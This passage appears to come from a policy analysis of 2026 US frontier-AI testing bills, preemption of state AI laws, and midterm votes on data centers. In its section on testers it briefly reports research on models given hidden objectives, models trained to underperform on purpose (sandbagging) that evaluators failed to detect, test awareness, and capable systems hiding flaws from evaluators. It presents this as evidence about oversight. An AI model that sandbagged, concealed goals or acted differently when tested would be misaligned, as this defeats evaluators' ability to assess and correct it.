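The July FRONTIER Act would let each very large developer choose and pay its own verifier. King expects competition to keep verifiers honest, because developers will avoid those with a reputation for incompetence. But King also expects developers to avoid slow or expensive verifiers, and thorough testing is usually slow and expensive.

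Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US audit firms, found that in 39 percent of the audits it reviewed in 2024 the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The share was 20 percent at the four largest firms. The board selects riskier audits for review, and a poor audit does not mean the accounts are wrong. The largest firms' better record gives King's argument some support, since they have the most to lose from a scandal. But while the board can check an auditor's work against a company's invoices and bank statements, AI verifiers would have no comparable record of how a model will behave next year.

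The best evidence on who should pay outside testers comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59 percent did. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

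Congress could copy this arrangement without hiring government evaluators. Developers would pay into a fund, and the Commerce Department would assign the verifiers and repeat some of their tests. The July bill already has a similar safeguard, which requires a verifier to send its twice-yearly assessment to the developer and the government at the same time. The June draft, by contrast, would have weakened verifiers' incentive to be careful. It made them immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Financial auditors have that incentive partly because investors can sue them for carelessness.

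Resident government examiners, who do not depend on the company for their fees, have also failed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as for similar banks. They had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, when workers found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost all the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. The commission had let the plant run for weeks past the date its staff had proposed for an inspection. Its inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision. The resident program began shortly before the last meltdown at a US power reactor, in 1979. There have been none since, but the industry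 also made many other changes after that accident.

Government examiners therefore look like the better choice for finding problems, if the law also makes their agency respond to what they find. The SAFE AI Act could require the Secretary of Commerce to answer each serious finding in writing by a deadline.

Examiners also need independence from politicians. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described fears that officials might alter or play down the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders cannot check which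 view is right.

An independent tester still needs access. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth team failed without that access, which ordinary customers also lack. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some of the main results in Anthropic's report on those models rely on internal methods and setups that the public cannot use, though it found similar practices across the industry.

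AISI depends on developers' cooperation. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing in September, eWeek reported, and AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. All three bills would improve on this by making outside evaluation a legal duty. Employees can also tell an evaluator where to look. The June draft would have protected them from retaliation for reporting violations and given those punished double their lost pay. The July bill dropped that protection.

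### Are there enough testers?

CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year. ABC News reports that this is about one-eighth of AISI's budget. The center hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute is now acting director.

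If a qualified evaluator costs $400,000 a year in pay and overhead, CAISI's budget would cover 25 evaluators and leave nothing for computing. Placing 10 resident evaluators at each of five large developers would take 50 people and cost $20 million a year, twice the center's budget.

Trahan and Obernolte's June draft would have solved much of this problem. It authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, enough for 250 evaluators at the same cost each, and let the center pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The center could also have charged fees to verifiers and large developers. But an authorization only sets a ceiling, and Congress would still have had to vote for the money each year.

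The July FRONTIER Act left out this funding and the special pay. A single line in its definitions section creates the post of Under Secretary, who would license the verifiers. Critics say the bill gives the office almost no support. The bill's defenders can reply that developers would pay for most of the testing, but the office would still need experts who could recognize a bad verifier. Even King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI.

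Banking shows what can happen when examiners are scarce. In 1983 a federal office that supervised savings banks moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its examiners quit. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, economists at the Federal Reserve, found in a 2021 study that the banks under that office then took more risks and were more likely to fail than similar banks elsewhere.

Even a well-funded institute may have to pause some of its tests. After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It was ready to resume most of its evaluation work about two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a license depended on such tests, a similar pause would delay every model waiting for approval. Congress could reduce that risk by licensing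 several testers with separate systems.

### What each side would accept as proof

Supporters of private verifiers would look for a good track record, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could go years without an obvious failure. Supporters of government testing would want evidence that evaluators find serious problems before the developer does, and that the developer must fix them before release.

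Opponents of mandatory testing would care more about false alarms. They would want evidence that a failed test predicts real harm and that safe models are cleared quickly. Researchers who study test awareness set a different standard. Cheema's goal is a model that behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested, because a pass would then be informative even if the model recognized the test.

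Blind trials could provide some of this evidence. One team would plant dangerous behavior in some models and leave others alone, and the evaluators would have to tell them apart without knowing how many were dangerous. Congress could require verifiers and government evaluators to pass such a trial before they judge real models, and to publish their misses and false alarms. AISI tried something similar in 2025 with five models, some of which one team had trained to underperform on purpose. The evaluators could not reliably identify those models.

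Better results would probably not persuade those who want to ban superintelligence. In these trials, people plant the flaws, and a system more capable than its evaluators might hide a flaw in ways no person would think of. Supporters of a ban would more likely want researchers to explain from a model's internal workings why it is safe, which nobody can yet do for a frontier model.

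## Whether federal law should override state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier model developers, while Congress has passed none. In June and July 2026, Lori Trahan sponsored federal proposals that would have overridden these laws, and both met opposition from her own party. Her November revision would leave stronger state laws in force, but Republicans and much of the industry still want an override in return for their support.

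### Floors, ceilings and freezes

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law. Congress can decide how far this preemption goes. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. A ceiling stops states from requiring more than federal law does. A freeze stops states from enforcing their laws for a set period, even if Congress has written no rules of its own.

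Suppose a federal law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois can require a report within 24 hours if the federal law is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling. Under a freeze, Illinois would have to wait until the freeze ended to impose its own deadline, even if Congress had set no reporting deadline.

A federal law can override some state laws without mentioning them. Courts set aside a state rule if a company cannot comply with both it and federal law, or if the rule would obstruct what Congress was trying to do. Drafters who want to set only a minimum standard therefore usually add a clause that protects stronger state laws.

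| Federal text | Form | What states could not do |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill (May 2025) | Ten-year freeze | Enforce most laws that regulate AI |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Three-year freeze | Specifically regulate how companies develop models |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | Ceiling on three subjects, with no end date | Require disclosures or audits about catastrophic risk, or incident reports |
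| FRONTIER Act (November 2026 revision), SAFE AI Act (December 2026 draft), MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Floor | Nothing, if the state law is stronger |

### How the override shrank

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for Trump's budget bill, which included the ten-year freeze. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the freeze so that states would have to accept it to get money from a $500 million fund. Seventeen Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to strike the freeze, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, casting the only vote against.

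The size of that vote exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to strike the freeze once it was clear he would lose. But the vote showed that Republicans would not reliably support an override that offered voters no federal protection in exchange.

In November 2025 Trump called for a single federal standard, and House Republican leaders looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected.

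Trump then acted alone, issuing the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. He threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those laws. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws except those on child safety.

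An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the task force has to persuade a judge that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI safety. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, still signed the RAISE Act just over a week after the order, and Illinois passed its own law the following summer. The order may have discouraged other states.

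The June 2026 draft from Trahan and Jay Obernolte was the first of these attempts to include substantial federal duties for developers. For three years, it would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them, Roll Call reported. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described the override as part of a broader plan that would also write existing federal AI programs into law.

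A document from Trahan's office listed some of the state laws affected. The draft would have suspended a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks for AI-generated content. The document said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national version. Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

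House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs ARI, called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. ARI was already running advertisements against it in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state.

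### The clause in the July bill

The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower. The House text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification related to that risk, and reports of safety or security incidents. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate how people use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own agencies. California's training-data law would probably have survived this version because it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

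The clause covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date, so states would have lost their say on those subjects permanently rather than for three years.

It is unclear whether "new" refers to duties that a state creates after the federal law passes, which would leave California's SB 53 in force, or to any duty beyond the federal ones, in which case SB 53 would largely be overridden. The clause says that states may not "adopt or enforce" such laws, which suggests that it covers existing laws. The sponsors' aim of avoiding a patchwork of state rules, reported from their summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), suggests the same.

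On that broader reading, the bill would have left a gap between the end of the state duties and the start of the federal duties replacing them. The override has no delayed start, so it would have applied from the day the bill became law. California could have lost its incident reports that day, up to 180 days before the Commerce Department had to set up a system for receiving federal ones. The gap would have lasted longer if the department missed its deadline. Congress could avoid this by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty begins.

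The override also covers more models than the federal duties do. A developer would have to report an incident to the Commerce Department only if it involved a frontier model, but the clause would bar states from requiring reports of safety incidents involving any "AI model". If a company lost control of a model just below the bill's computing threshold, the bill would not require it to report the incident, and a state could not require a report through a law aimed at developers.

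State attorneys general would have kept only a weak role in enforcing the federal rules. They could sue a developer, but not while the US attorney general was already suing over the same violation. If a state sued first and the US attorney general followed, the court would have to put the state's case on hold. The Justice Department could therefore delay state suits against a company it wanted to protect by filing its own case and pursuing it slowly.

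### Why Democrats called it a nonstarter

Many Democrats rejected the July clause outright, although in some respects the bill required more of companies than the state laws it would have replaced. California requires companies to report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it to California only on some other ground, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe. The July bill has no injury requirement for loss of control, and it also requires annual audits, which California does not.

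The objection makes more sense if it is about the future. Once the clause became law, states could not have written stricter rules on the three subjects even if they thought the federal ones had failed, and Congress rarely returns to a subject quickly. Under the July bill, the official in charge of the rules would have answered to Trump's Commerce Secretary. Democrats who distrust the administration would have given up laws that Democratic governors had signed in all three states, in exchange for rules the administration might not enforce.

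In June, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which is a fair test. The July bill comes close to meeting it if only its duties are compared with the state laws of 2026. It fails if one also considers that the bill would override state laws months before the federal duties took effect, and would stop states from requiring reports of some incidents without requiring those reports itself.

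### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul agreed to sign it only after its sponsors accepted changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes Illinois's SB 315, which also starts in 2027, as similar. SB 315's main addition is annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state requires, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

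| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months |
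| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Every year, starting within a year of enactment |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Civil penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | In stages after enactment |

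These state laws require companies to write down what they do about risk, and punish them if they lie or fail to report. None of them lets an official stop a company from releasing a model merely because it is dangerous. The three federal testing bills would do much more, so a state law is a poor substitute for any of them.

Rob Bonta and Josh Becker's California bill of December 2026 would go much further by capping the computing power that labs use for self-improving AI. Most of the leading American labs have their headquarters in California, so the state could enforce the cap against them.

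### How much do the laws conflict?

Nothing in the table requires a company to do something that another state forbids. For example, a developer with $20 billion in revenue that discovers a serious incident at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027 would have until 9 a.m. on 4 March to tell New York and until 16 March to tell California. One thorough report, sent to every state by the earliest deadline, would meet them all. The developer could also hire an auditor for Illinois in 2028 without breaking California or New York law.

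The three states' laws do duplicate each other. They define incidents slightly differently, so lawyers have to check each event several times, and each state has its own office and forms. If each state's rules cost a developer $2 million a year, the total would be $6 million, or 0.03 percent of revenue for the company with $20 billion in revenue. If 20 states passed such laws, the total would rise to $40 million, which is 0.2 percent of that company's revenue but 8 percent for a company with $500 million. The complaint about paperwork is therefore weak for now, but it would be much stronger for a smaller developer if many more states passed such laws.

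The FRONTIER Act is evidence that the states have not gone in wildly different directions. It uses the same computing threshold as California's SB 53, and the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion for a catastrophe. It also keeps California's rule that companies send the government a summary every three months of the risks from their internal use of models. A company that already complies with SB 53 would have found much of the federal bill familiar.

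Most of the wider patchwork of state AI laws concerns other subjects. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025, on matters such as deepfakes, chatbots and government use of AI. The July clause would have left most of those measures in place and removed the state rules that conflict least.

### One national market

The better argument for a federal ceiling is that, without one, a state can set AI policy for people who can't vote there. A developer usually trains one model and sells it in all 50 states. If California limits how fast developers can improve their models, people in Ohio also have to wait longer for better ones. Companies can obey the strictest state's law without breaking any other state's, but then that law in effect governs the whole country.

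The courts will not necessarily stop one state from setting the pace of AI development for everyone. In 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. If Congress thinks a state should not have that much influence over AI, it will probably have to legislate.

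The July clause was poorly suited to this problem because it covered only disclosure, auditing and incident reports. A court might have let California keep a cap on computing power while striking down the reports that officials would need to check compliance. A clause about limits on training and research would have done more for a national market and taken less power from the states.

The federal government also has some practical advantages. The National Security Agency can run classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, which a state emergency office cannot do. One federal office that received every incident report could spot a pattern across companies sooner than three state offices that each received only some of the reports.

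Obernolte made the general case for national rules in July, saying the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road" while protecting Americans from catastrophic risk, Ripon Advance reported. But a federal floor would also give developers national rules. Those would be the only rules they faced if the floor were high enough that states saw no need to exceed it, or if Congress barred states from exceeding it.

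### States as the only working source of rules

Congress has had a poor record of passing AI legislation. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By then, California's law had been in force for more than eight months. If the Senate had kept the ten-year freeze in 2025, no state could have enforced such a law until 2035, and companies would have had no general duty to tell any American government about a serious incident.

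States can also correct mistakes sooner than Congress can. The summer's break-ins suggest that California set its threshold for reporting loss of control too high. Its legislature can lower the threshold in 2027 by amending one law, without needing 60 votes in the Senate or Trump's signature.

Congress has replaced a strong state law with a weak federal one before. In 2003 California passed a law that would have required senders to get permission before sending commercial email and let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. Two weeks before it was due to take effect, President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act, which overrode most of it. The federal law lets companies send unsolicited commercial email until the recipient asks them to stop, and ordinary recipients cannot sue.

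Temporary freezes can also become permanent. In 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, then kept renewing the ban until it made it permanent in 2016. The three-year limit in the June draft would have given states some assurance, but Congress could have extended it repeatedly, particularly if companies had built their compliance around the federal rules.

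These precedents are a good reason to distrust a federal law that sets weak rules and bars states from setting stronger ones, but they are a weaker argument against preemption in general. If Congress enacted government testing with the power to block a release, which no state has done, residents would be better protected than they are today even if their states gave up their disclosure rules.

### The bargain under discussion

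Under a trade discussed since at least June 2026, Republicans and companies would accept binding federal rules, and Democrats would accept limits on state laws. Stan reported in September, citing Reuters, that Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the Senate bill the most likely route to a law that year but reported disagreement over how far it should go. The talks produced no law before the election.

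Obernolte is the clearest supporter of the bargain, which he offered in both of his 2026 texts with Trahan. In 2025 he voted for the House budget bill that contained the ten-year freeze on state AI laws, without federal safety rules. He has since moved to supporting federal safety rules that states could not exceed.

Trahan has moved in the other direction. In June her office said the standards on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers "belong" at the federal level, but in November she dropped the override. Her continuing talks with Obernolte suggest she has not ruled out all limits on state law, but she has not said what limit she would accept.

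Maria Cantwell, who will probably chair the Senate Commerce Committee, joined Blackburn's effort in 2025 to strike the freeze on state AI laws. After the vote, Cantwell said that "we can't just run over good state consumer protection laws", and that Congress could now work on a national framework. Her position rules out a freeze like the one in 2025, but not a narrow ceiling on frontier safety rules, which Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has said Republicans would need from her.

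John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, also voted to strike the freeze, but so did almost every other senator. His talks with Amy Klobuchar are a better sign that he wants some kind of federal law, but neither senator has published a proposal for how it would treat state laws.

Rijo (2026) wrote in *Democrats win Congress* that the election result had upended Republican plans to override state laws on AI and privacy. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, which gives Democrats less reason to accept preemption in exchange for it. A month later, Hashim and colleagues noted that none of the three testing bills included an override and called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

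Republicans still have bargaining power because Trump can veto any of these bills. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto as an opportunity for light-touch rules. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks a federal standard could still emerge.

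The companies disagree on the terms too. Dario Amodei now wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed. If other developers took the same position, Republicans would lose much of the business support for barring stricter state laws.

A 2016 chemicals law shows how Congress could compromise on state AI laws. The industry wanted relief from differing state rules, and environmental groups wanted the Environmental Protection Agency to have the power to test and restrict old chemicals. Under the law, a state generally cannot restrict a chemical once the agency has assessed it and either found it safe or regulated the risk. States kept the restrictions adopted before 22 April 2016. The House passed the bill 403 to 12.

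An AI version of the chemicals law could keep the existing laws of California, New York and Illinois, and block new state rules on a danger only after federal evaluators had standards for it in force. If an administration never wrote the standards, companies would get no protection from new state rules, so they would have a reason to press for strong enough standards to be finished on time. But that law also made states wait while the agency studied a high-priority chemical, which can take more than three years. Congress would have to leave that part out, because several generations of AI models could appear in the meantime.

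## What voters asked for

Voters in 10 states decided local measures on data centers on 3 November 2026, and opponents of data centers won nearly all of them. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) cites those votes and the exit polls as evidence that "candidates who promised rules on AI won". Before the election, Greg Casar said Democrats would bring AI chief executives before Congress if they won the House, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) in the AI newsletter Transformer.

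The day after the election, Shakeel Hashim wrote that AI had not decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures, and argued that no candidate could credibly credit AI for a win or blame it for a loss.

### The local votes on data centers

Ballotpedia, a reference site on US elections, published the most detailed count. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 41 measures. Voters sided with opponents of data centers on 40 of them, approving 27 restrictions and rejecting 13 proposals that favored data centers.

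| State | Measures | What voters decided |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 21 | Approved 11 full or partial bans, 2 zoning rules, 1 voter-approval rule and 1 financial guarantee; rejected 4 rezonings, 1 development deal and 1 statement of support |
| Illinois | 7 | Rejected data centers in 7 advisory votes |
| Maine | 4 | Approved 3 six-month moratoriums and 1 partial ban |
| Kansas | 3 | Approved 3 partial bans |
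| California, Florida | 1 each | Approved full bans |
| Wisconsin | 1 | Required voter approval for a proposed site if the project costs more than $450 million |
| Nevada | 1 | Refused to allow data centers on an area of land |
| New Jersey | 1 | Rejected an advisory statement of support |
| North Dakota | 1 | Rejected a review requirement, the only result in the industry's favor |

Other counts differ. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counted 47 measures, 46 of which went against data centers. At least three of the six extra measures were in Maine, where Lundry found seven moratoriums. A Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) lists restrictions in nine states because it leaves out North Dakota. Totals of 38 or 39 restrictions come from early reports, published when some results were still uncertain. The votes took place in fewer than 41 jurisdictions, since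 the city of Wilmington, Ohio, held four of them.

Most of the results were lopsided. By Lundry's count, the side favoring restrictions won a median of about 77 percent of the vote. In Wilmington, about 80 percent of voters overturned the council's rezoning of 546 acres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. The side favoring restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Harwood's measure was one of nine that did not mention data centers by name. Those nine averaged 64 percent, compared with 76 percent for the rest.

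These places are not representative of the country. Many held a vote because residents were already fighting a project or had gathered signatures for a ban. Lundry counted roughly 260,000 votes across all 47 measures, about 0.2 percent of the number of people who voted in the 2022 midterms. But national polls also found large majorities against local data centers, so the opposition is probably not limited to these places.

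None of the measures concerned the testing of AI models or the liability of their developers. The measure in Perry, Ohio, was the closest to the electricity bills in Congress. It requires developers who want certain tax breaks to give the community financial guarantees. The bans most resemble the national moratorium that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want, but someone who votes to keep a data center out of town may not object to one in another state.

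### Races in which data centers were an issue

In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his Senate campaign and called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Brown, who won the race, also ran an ad accusing Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires.

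Husted sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which Chuck Schumer called "toothless". Gabe Evans, the Colorado Republican who led the House version, also lost. Supporting a weak bill on electricity costs evidently did not protect either of them, though both might have lost in such a year whatever they did about data centers.

Democrats also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans after campaigning for a hard line on data centers (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Greg Abbott. Abbott halted new grid connections, so he is not a clear example of a data-center supporter. Hinojosa's platform also covered many other subjects, so her victory alone cannot show how much data centers mattered to voters.

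Campaigns thought the subject would help them. Democrats ran ads against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to the Semafor report. The party's House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centers in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races, often attacking Republicans over tax breaks for developers. One ad in Montana, unusually, showed Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

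However, campaign operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* before the vote that messages against data centers were performing poorly. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that so many candidates had turned against data centers that the ads no longer set Democrats apart. Campaigns may also have run the ads more in difficult races, which would make the comparison weak evidence of whether the ads worked.

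### Did supporters of data centers lose because of them?

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) concluded that the strongest supporters of AI in Congress were the most likely to lose. Newsweek had rated every member on AI policy from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), and 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election were boosters.

Supporting this conclusion requires knowing the share of boosters among the Republicans who won, which Newsweek did not publish. If 80 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, a random group of 15 would include 12 on average, and 13 or more about 40 percent of the time. If only 60 percent were boosters, a group would include 13 or more about 3 percent of the time, and the result would be much more interesting.

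Party is the most obvious alternative explanation. Republicans averaged 3.64 on Newsweek's data-center scale and Democrats 1.97, so when voters turn against Republicans for any reason, the losers will mostly be data-center supporters. Losers also tend to come from competitive districts. At least five of the 13 boosters, including Evans, had won by less than two percentage points in 2024, so a small national swing was enough to defeat them.

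The Senate figures are weaker still. Newsweek reported that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40 percent. The 60 percent figure is correct only if it includes Darline Graham of South Carolina, whom Newsweek included for receiving AI money rather than for her score.

A better test would compare Republicans with similar 2024 margins but different records on data centers, and it would use complete results. Republicans won 220 House seats in 2024 and at most 175 in 2026, so the first 15 defeated incumbents were only part of the party's losses.

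### What the polls measured

Very few people name AI when polls ask for the single most important issue. In a New York Times/Siena poll published on 23 October, voters could name any issue, and less than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll released three days later, 3 percent picked AI as "the most important problem facing the US today".

In exit polls, more than half of voters said data centers were a major factor in their vote, but they were not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

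These results can both be right. A voter who blames a data center for a $30 increase in their monthly electricity bill may name the cost of living as the top issue and still call data centers a major factor. Reason makes a similar argument, noting that higher electricity prices are voters' main concern about data centers. Respondents can also call many issues major but can choose only one as the most important.

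Polling by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research center, also suggests that people can think AI is moving too fast and still choose a candidate for other reasons. Its October 2026 report is titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, but the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

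Voters in the largest survey, the AP Voter Poll, also put the economy first, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Opinion on building data centers nearby was much less divided. In August, University of Massachusetts researchers found that most Democrats, independents and Republicans opposed local data centers, as they explain in TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

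| Poll (2026) | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Voters | Most important issue for their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5 percent AI or data centers; 22 percent the economy |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Voters | Most important problem facing the US | 3 percent AI |
| NBC News, October | Voters | Most important issue facing the country | 3 percent AI data centers |
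| AP Voter Poll, November | About 80,000 voters in all 50 states | Most important issue facing the country | About 40 percent the economy; about 30 percent the state of democracy |
| Exit polls, November | Midterm voters | Whether AI data centers were a factor in their vote | More than half said a major factor |
| University of Massachusetts, August | 1,000 adults | Building data centers in their community | 65 percent opposed |
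| Gallup, May | Americans | Building an AI data center in their community | About 70 percent opposed |
| Bowling Green State University, October | Ohioans | A temporary ban on new data centers | 71 percent in favor |

In the Massachusetts survey, 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans opposed a local data center. CBS News found that most Republican voters were also opposed but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so for most of them the issue did not outweigh party loyalty.

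A few Republican voters switching parties over data centers could decide a close Senate race but would explain little of a landslide. Suppose half of a state's voters normally choose Republicans, half of those oppose a local data center, and 4 percent of these opponents switch to the Democrat because of it. Then 1 percent of all voters have switched, and the margin changes by two percentage points.

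Democrats seem to have an advantage on AI data centers. They led by 21 points on the issue among battleground voters in a Hart Research exit poll released by the advocacy group Climate Power, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). This lead does not show how many people voted because of the issue.

### Opinions on data centers and on frontier models

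Trahan writes that "AI and data centers" were a major factor for voters in the exit polls, but the question reported by CBS News and Reason was about AI data centers. A voter could object to a data center's water use without a view on whether the government should test frontier models.

When the Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain their opposition to data centers in their own words, 28 percent mentioned environmental harm and 15 percent mentioned effects on their quality of life, such as noise. These are good reasons to regulate where companies build and how much water they use, but they do not help Congress decide whether private verifiers or government evaluators should examine an AI model.

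The candidates did not give voters a clear choice on frontier models either. On Newsweek's scale, the average Republican and Democrat in Congress were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centers. Some individual candidates differed much more, but party was a far better guide to a candidate's position on data centers than on AI safety.

Polls suggest that the public would welcome rules for AI developers. AP-NORC found that most adults think AI is developing too fast, and a Transformer poll, published in the same series as Trahan's essay, carried the headline *Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown*. The Transformer result concerns what voters want from a future candidate, so it doesn't explain why they chose a member of Congress in 2026. Support for a slowdown also doesn't show which policy voters prefer, since Dario Amodei's 60-to-90-day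 wait, a cap on computing power and a permanent ban on superintelligence would all slow development.

### How far the mandate goes

Trahan is right that voters in these communities chose limits on data centers. She also concludes that candidates won by promising rules on AI, but her evidence does not show this. The measures did not concern AI models, and the exit polls cannot separate the effect of data centers from everything else that hurt Republicans. Hashim's view fits the national results better. Lundry similarly described an affordability election in which data centers were the part voters could see.

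Casar promised his hearings before the election, on the condition that Democrats won the House, so the case that voters asked for them is somewhat different. But there is no sign that many voters knew of the promise, let alone chose a candidate because of it.

A small group of committed voters can still influence a party. Hashim and colleagues report that Brad Carson, who leads the Public First network and ARI, described politics as "stitching together intense voters". They point to abortion and gun safety, which were never among most voters' top five issues but can swing elections. This gives Democrats a reason to take AI safety seriously in future elections even if few people voted on it in 2026, but it does not show that voters in 2026 approved of a particular testing bill.

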